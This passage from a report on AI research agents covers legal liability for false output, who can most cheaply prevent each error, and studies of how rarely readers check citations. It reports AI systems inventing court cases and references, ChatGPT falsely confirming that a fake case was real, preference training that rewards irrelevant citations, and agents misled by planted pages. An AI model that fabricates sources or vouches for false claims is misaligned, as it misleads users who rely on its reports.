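Providers' terms place most of the checking on the user. In terms effective December 11, 2024, OpenAI told users outside Europe not to treat its output as a sole source of truth and to evaluate its accuracy before using or sharing it. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic similarly told users in its 2025 consumer terms not to rely on output without confirming it independently. These instructions are hard to reconcile with a product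 whose main attraction is that it reads hundreds of sources for the user.

A contract does not bind a person whom a report falsely accuses, and consumer law may override some of the contract's limits on liability. The liability that remains depends on the kind of harm and the country.

#### The United States

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Its reasons included the product's warnings about errors, the journalist's disbelief and the lack of proof that OpenAI was at fault. The journalist never published the claim. The outcome might be different if a reader believed and passed on a report with citations, since citations give the reader a reason to think that the agent has checked its claims.

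In an older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as technical tools. An operator would want a court to treat its reports like the encyclopedia, while an injured user would argue that they are more like the charts. The operator also differs from a publisher because its own system composed the text.

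The same point matters for Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. A passage quoted from a web page fits that description fairly well, but a sentence that combines three pages and adds an unsupported figure fits it badly, because nobody else provided the figure.

#### The European Union

In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. As in Walters, the subject of the statement brought the case, not a user, but here the operator lost. An injunction orders a company to stop making a claim but does not compensate readers who believed it.

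For injured users, the main change is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. If a defective component caused the harm, its manufacturer may be liable too, so an injured user could claim against a model developer as well as the operator. Neither can exclude this liability in its terms. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so liability for a defect in such a model would fall on the company that built a product with it.

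Two limits reduce the directive's importance for research reports. First, it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If a user stopped taking prescribed medicine because of the supplement report and had a stroke, that would be a covered kind of harm, unlike an investor's losses on the supplement company. Second, according to the directive's preamble, information is not itself a product. A court would have to decide whether a false sentence is information or a sign that the software is defective, and the answer could determine the case.

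The EU's AI Act instead sets duties that public authorities enforce. A research agent counts as high-risk if its purpose is to help a court research facts and law, but not merely because it writes reports. High-risk agents will have to meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight once that part of the Act applies.

#### A wrong answer with the right link

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, comes closest to the problem of an unsupported citation. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but linked to a page of the airline's website that gave the opposite rule. A tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the argument that the passenger should have compared the answer with the linked page.

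The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the airline could easily have described its own policy correctly. An operator that reports on other people's trials knows much less about its subject. But the tribunal's reasoning does challenge the assumption that providing a link makes the reader responsible for checking.

### Who can prevent each failure most cheaply

Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society spends less on avoiding harm. For research agents, that party differs from one failure to another.

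A developer can train a model to be less likely to invent facts or obey a hidden instruction. This benefits every product that uses the model and saves thousands of operators from correcting the same tendency separately. But a developer does not choose another company's search service or see its logs, and it cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Strict liability for every false sentence might lead developers to make models decline more often. That would make the models less useful for ordinary questions, though someone facing a dangerous decision might welcome it.

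**The operator.** Only the operator has the record of the run, the list of fetched pages and control over the finished report. Take the supplement report in which 20 of 40 claims lack support, and assume that the operator's automatic judge catches 14 of the 20 for $1. A careful reader might find all 20, but at three minutes per claim this takes two hours. If the reader's time is worth $40 an hour, the comparison is

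operator: $1 ÷ 14 errors ≈ $0.07 per error

reader: $80 ÷ 20 errors = $4 per error.

The prices are invented, but the operator would still have an advantage if they were very different. That advantage also grows with the number of users, because an operator can build the check once for all of them.

The case for holding an operator responsible is weaker when it comes to whether a report is true. An operator cannot employ experts in every field, and a small one may depend on a model and a search service it cannot inspect. Unlike any single reader, though, an operator sees many runs. The same user-written pages turn up for many different questions, so an operator could notice when dozens of reports began to rely on one forum comment. It would have to keep and analyse records of what people research, and some users would object to that with good reason.

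The user knows what is at stake, but an operator can't tell whether someone wants the supplement report for a school essay or as a reason to stop taking medicine. In the example, the automatic judge passes 24 claims, of which six lack support. Checking all 24 would take the reader 72 minutes, worth $48, or $8 for each unsupported claim. That is too much for the essay and very little for the medicine, and only the user can make that choice. This doesn't mean the user should bear every loss. Checking the cited pages won't reveal a trial that the agent left out, and a person whom the report defames had no chance to check anything.

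By this test, operators should be responsible for invented links, dropped citations and unvetted connectors. Operators and developers should share responsibility for unsupported claims. Users should be responsible when they rely on a claim clearly marked as uncertain for a decision whose stakes only they knew. The terms quoted above don't make these distinctions. They treat an invented link, which a program could have caught with almost no effort, the same as a subtle error that would have taken an expert hours to find.

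Planted sources fit the scheme least well. The seller could prevent the harm most easily by not publishing the false reviews, and consumer law in the EU and the US already forbids much of this. But a seller may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The search service and the operator are the next best placed to act, because they can remove the pages for everyone once they know about them. However, they have little reason to look for these pages while the reader bears the loss.

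## What is left for the user to check

Even if an operator blocked every invented link and marked every doubtful citation, a reader of the supplement report would still have to decide which of its 40 claims to check before acting on them. Studies of cited AI answers suggest that most readers would check few. But these studies used search summaries and short answers, and readers may treat a long report differently.

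### How often readers open the sources

Browsing records provide the best evidence on everyday behaviour. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the searches of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link in it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them most often for questions, and a few sentences can sometimes answer those.

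People check more often in experiments, perhaps because they know that someone is watching. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions in March 2024. The 197 who received citations could hover over a citation's number to see the source's address. They did this for 9.8% of the cited answers, and more than half never did it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. The sample is tiny, but that rate is strikingly low for people whose task was to judge accuracy.

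Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which pages 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each person had a chatbot that gave its answers with links, and three of its six answers were wrong. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one non-AI page for every question, while 63 never visited one. The chatbot's links accounted for only about 1% of these visits, so people who checked almost always found their own pages. A search button beside the chatbot made this easy.

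People were no more likely to visit such a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their general trust in chatbots mattered more. Visiting more web pages did not predict better answers either. People who made more use of other AI tools did better overall, but no better on the particular questions where they used those tools more. The kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion may therefore do better even without it.

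Surveys give a much higher figure. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents said they cross-checked AI output against other sources. Someone who checks one answer in 20 could truthfully say the same, so the survey doesn't show how many claims people check.

### Whether citations raise trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI summaries on nine topics and asked how far they trusted each one. Reference links raised trust on average, and did so equally whether all the links were original or the researchers had replaced one with a broken or invented reference. This is a weak test of how bad references affect trust, because the researchers replaced only one link in each of seven summaries, and participants who did not open it would probably not have noticed. In the other two summaries, Google's original references were already faulty.

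In the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, people also trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The effect was small, as the published test statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results don't establish this. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When they had checked the random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant.

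*Search Arena* (2025) provides better evidence on irrelevant citations. It analysed people's preferences between answers from models with web search. People were more likely to prefer answers with more supporting citations (regression coefficient 0.29), but the effect of irrelevant citations was almost as large (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These people evidently did not reward citations for being relevant, although preferring an answer is not the same as trusting it. Developers who train models on such preferences may encourage the models to add irrelevant citations.

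Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people comparing answers to scientific questions preferred those with fewer citations but more varied sources.

### Warnings, confidence displays and explanations

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting. Green marked statements where Google had found similar content, and orange marked those where it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust, even when a summary contained both colours. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its limits, had no average effect.

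Lower trust is useful only if it makes people reject wrong claims more often than right ones, which this experiment did not measure. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which users trusted an AI system less when it hedged in the first person, and answered more accurately. But in the study by Yazan and colleagues, people using a warm chatbot with emojis had about twice the odds of agreeing with it when it was wrong as people using a neutral one.

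Irons and colleagues measured how different kinds of help affect checking. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, and made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation of the answer. The last column below is calculated from the averages in the others.

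| Help | Seconds per judgment | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The calculation works because 30% of the answers were wrong, which fixes the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

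wrong answers accepted = (answers accepted − judgments right + 30%) ÷ 60%.

For the AI explanation, this gives (86.5 − 80.8 + 30) ÷ 60, so people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers and caught the other 40%. Overall accuracy can still be high, because 70% of the answers are right and people who accept nearly everything do well on those.

The model that wrote the explanations was told to justify each answer, so the result does not show that every AI checker would mislead people this badly. The result does support tools that show readers the relevant paragraphs and let them judge the answer themselves. But when an answer summarised several parts of an article, people judged it more accurately with the full text than with the AI explanation, and possibly more accurately than with the paragraphs alone.

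### When nobody checks

Three cases show what can happen when unverified references reach professional work. None of them is known to involve a deep research system.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases.

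US federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, in part because they had stood by fake, AI-generated court decisions after the opposing airline's lawyers could not find them. Searching a legal database would have exposed the fake decisions before filing.

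Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. A corrected version in October removed those citations and an invented quotation from a court judgment. It also disclosed that the work had involved a set of tools based on GPT-4o.

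That disclosure doesn't prove that GPT-4o invented the references, but Deloitte was responsible for checking them however they were produced. The firm repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department could also have checked a sample before publication, but in effect it left that to an outside reader.

Rao and colleagues mention a paper with co-authors from Tsinghua University that was withdrawn from ICLR, a machine learning conference, after reviewers identified AI-generated references. Rao and colleagues do not name the tool. The paper's authors were the first people responsible for checking the references, and they lost the publication. The reviewers who did check them were unpaid.

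Authors can't count on reviewers to check references. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Of 75 authors who used AI, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The samples are small, but interviews in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) support the same conclusion. Reviewers said they had growing reasons to distrust citations, but checking them had little place in the review process. They saw that AI could speed up the checking but hesitated to rely on its judgment.

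In the first two cases, the people who put their names to the work bore the consequences, not the company that made the model. The invented references were also the easiest kind of error to catch, because a reader can spot them by searching for the source and not finding it.

### How many claims to check

A reader who cannot check every claim can check a random sample. If a share p of the claims in a very long report is wrong, a reader who checks n randomly chosen claims has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one error.

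If 10% of claims are wrong, ten checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 29 checks have about a 95% chance. The odds are slightly better in a short report, because each claim found to be correct noticeably raises the share of errors among the claims left. If four of the 40 claims in the supplement report are wrong, ten checks have a 70% chance of finding at least one of them, and 21 checks have a 95% chance.

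These figures hold only if the reader recognises every error. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article caught about 74% of errors. At that rate, the 65% chance falls to about 53%. At the rate for people with the AI explanations, it would fall to about 34%.

If nine of a report's 40 claims were wrong, ten random checks would miss all nine about 5% of the time. Ten checks that find no errors therefore make it unlikely that a quarter of the claims are wrong, but they don't show that the report is nearly free of errors.

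Random checks work worst against a single error in an important place. If a supplement seller has planted one false claim among the 40 claims, ten random checks have only a 25% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 38 checks. The reader can start with the claims that affect whether someone buys the supplement. The false one is probably among them, because a seller has no reason to falsify details like the year of a trial.

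For the supplement report, a sensible procedure would be:

1. **Write down the decision.** It might be whether to take the supplement alongside prescribed medicine.
2. **Mark the claims that could change it.** Perhaps six of the 40 qualify, such as the average fall in blood pressure, the kind of patients in the trials and any interaction with the medicine.
3. **Check each of the six against its cited page.** The reader finds the exact passage and compares the number, the patients and any conditions.
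4. **Check the six against an independent source.** This is the step that can expose a false page.
5. **Look for what is missing.** One search of a trial registry may reveal trials that found no change.
6. **Check ten of the other 34 claims at random.** A random number generator is better than choosing by eye, because people tend to pick claims that already look suspicious and skip plausible ones.

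If one of the randomly chosen claims fails its check, the reader can no longer assume that the unchecked claims are sound. The report may still be useful as a list of sources to read, but the reader then needs to check every claim they plan to repeat.

### Why a second source has to be independent

Readers can't tell that a cited page is wrong just by opening it, because a report that repeats the seller's figure of 15 mmHg will match the page. They need evidence from a source that would not contain the same error.

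Suppose a source gives a wrong figure 20% of the time. If two such sources make their mistakes independently, both are wrong only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and they will seldom give the same wrong figure. If the second source copied the first, the chance that both are wrong is still 20%. More copies don't reduce that chance, so planted pages that appear to confirm each other can be very persuasive without adding any evidence.

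A reader can check whether sources are independent by tracing each figure back to where it first appeared. Two newspaper articles about the same trial count as one source, while a second trial with different patients, researchers and funding counts as another. A regulator's review is partly independent if the regulator examined the trial data, but not if it only summarised the published article. To check a quotation or a court decision, the reader needs only the original document.

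The user should also word the search neutrally, as DREAM's grader does with its queries. Even then, searching can mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate the articles as true. In their own study, many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and the researchers suspect that people who had seen the chatbot's answer before searching settled for a single page that agreed with it.

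Asking a second AI system is quick, but that system may find the same planted pages on the web. Its answer is more useful if it leads the reader to a trial or document that the first system did not cite.

### Whether the agent still saves time

Irons and colleagues give the most direct measurement of checking time, 45.8 seconds per judgment. At that rate, checking all 40 claims against their sources would take about 31 minutes. In tests by Rao and colleagues, Google's deep research system cited 113 web addresses per question, and checking each one once would take about 86 minutes.

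These estimates are probably too low. The participants judged short answers, five at a time, against a single news article written for the general public. Someone checking a research report has to open dozens of pages, some of them technical papers. The 45.8 seconds also covers only correct judgments, and it leaves out the work of establishing whether a claim is true, which often takes much longer than comparing it with the source.

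There is less evidence on the time that agents save. Yazan and colleagues cite studies in which people needed fewer queries with an AI search tool than with a search engine, or verified claims faster with a chatbot than with Wikipedia passages. In the second case, the chatbot users were about as accurate overall but did worse when its explanation was wrong. Neither result compares a long report with the same research done by hand, so readers have to make their own estimate:

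time saved = time to do the research by hand − time to read the report − time to check it.

Suppose the research on the supplement would take six hours by hand, and the report takes half an hour to read. The reader spends 15 minutes on each of the six decisive claims, 20 minutes looking for missing trials and about eight minutes in total on the ten random checks. Checking takes just under two hours, so after reading and checking, the agent saves the reader about three and a half hours.

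If the decision depended on 20 claims instead of six, checking them at the same rate would take five hours. Together with the other checks, that would use up almost all the time the agent saved. An agent is therefore most useful when a decision depends on a few claims that the reader can verify, or when the reader mainly wants to know which sources to read.
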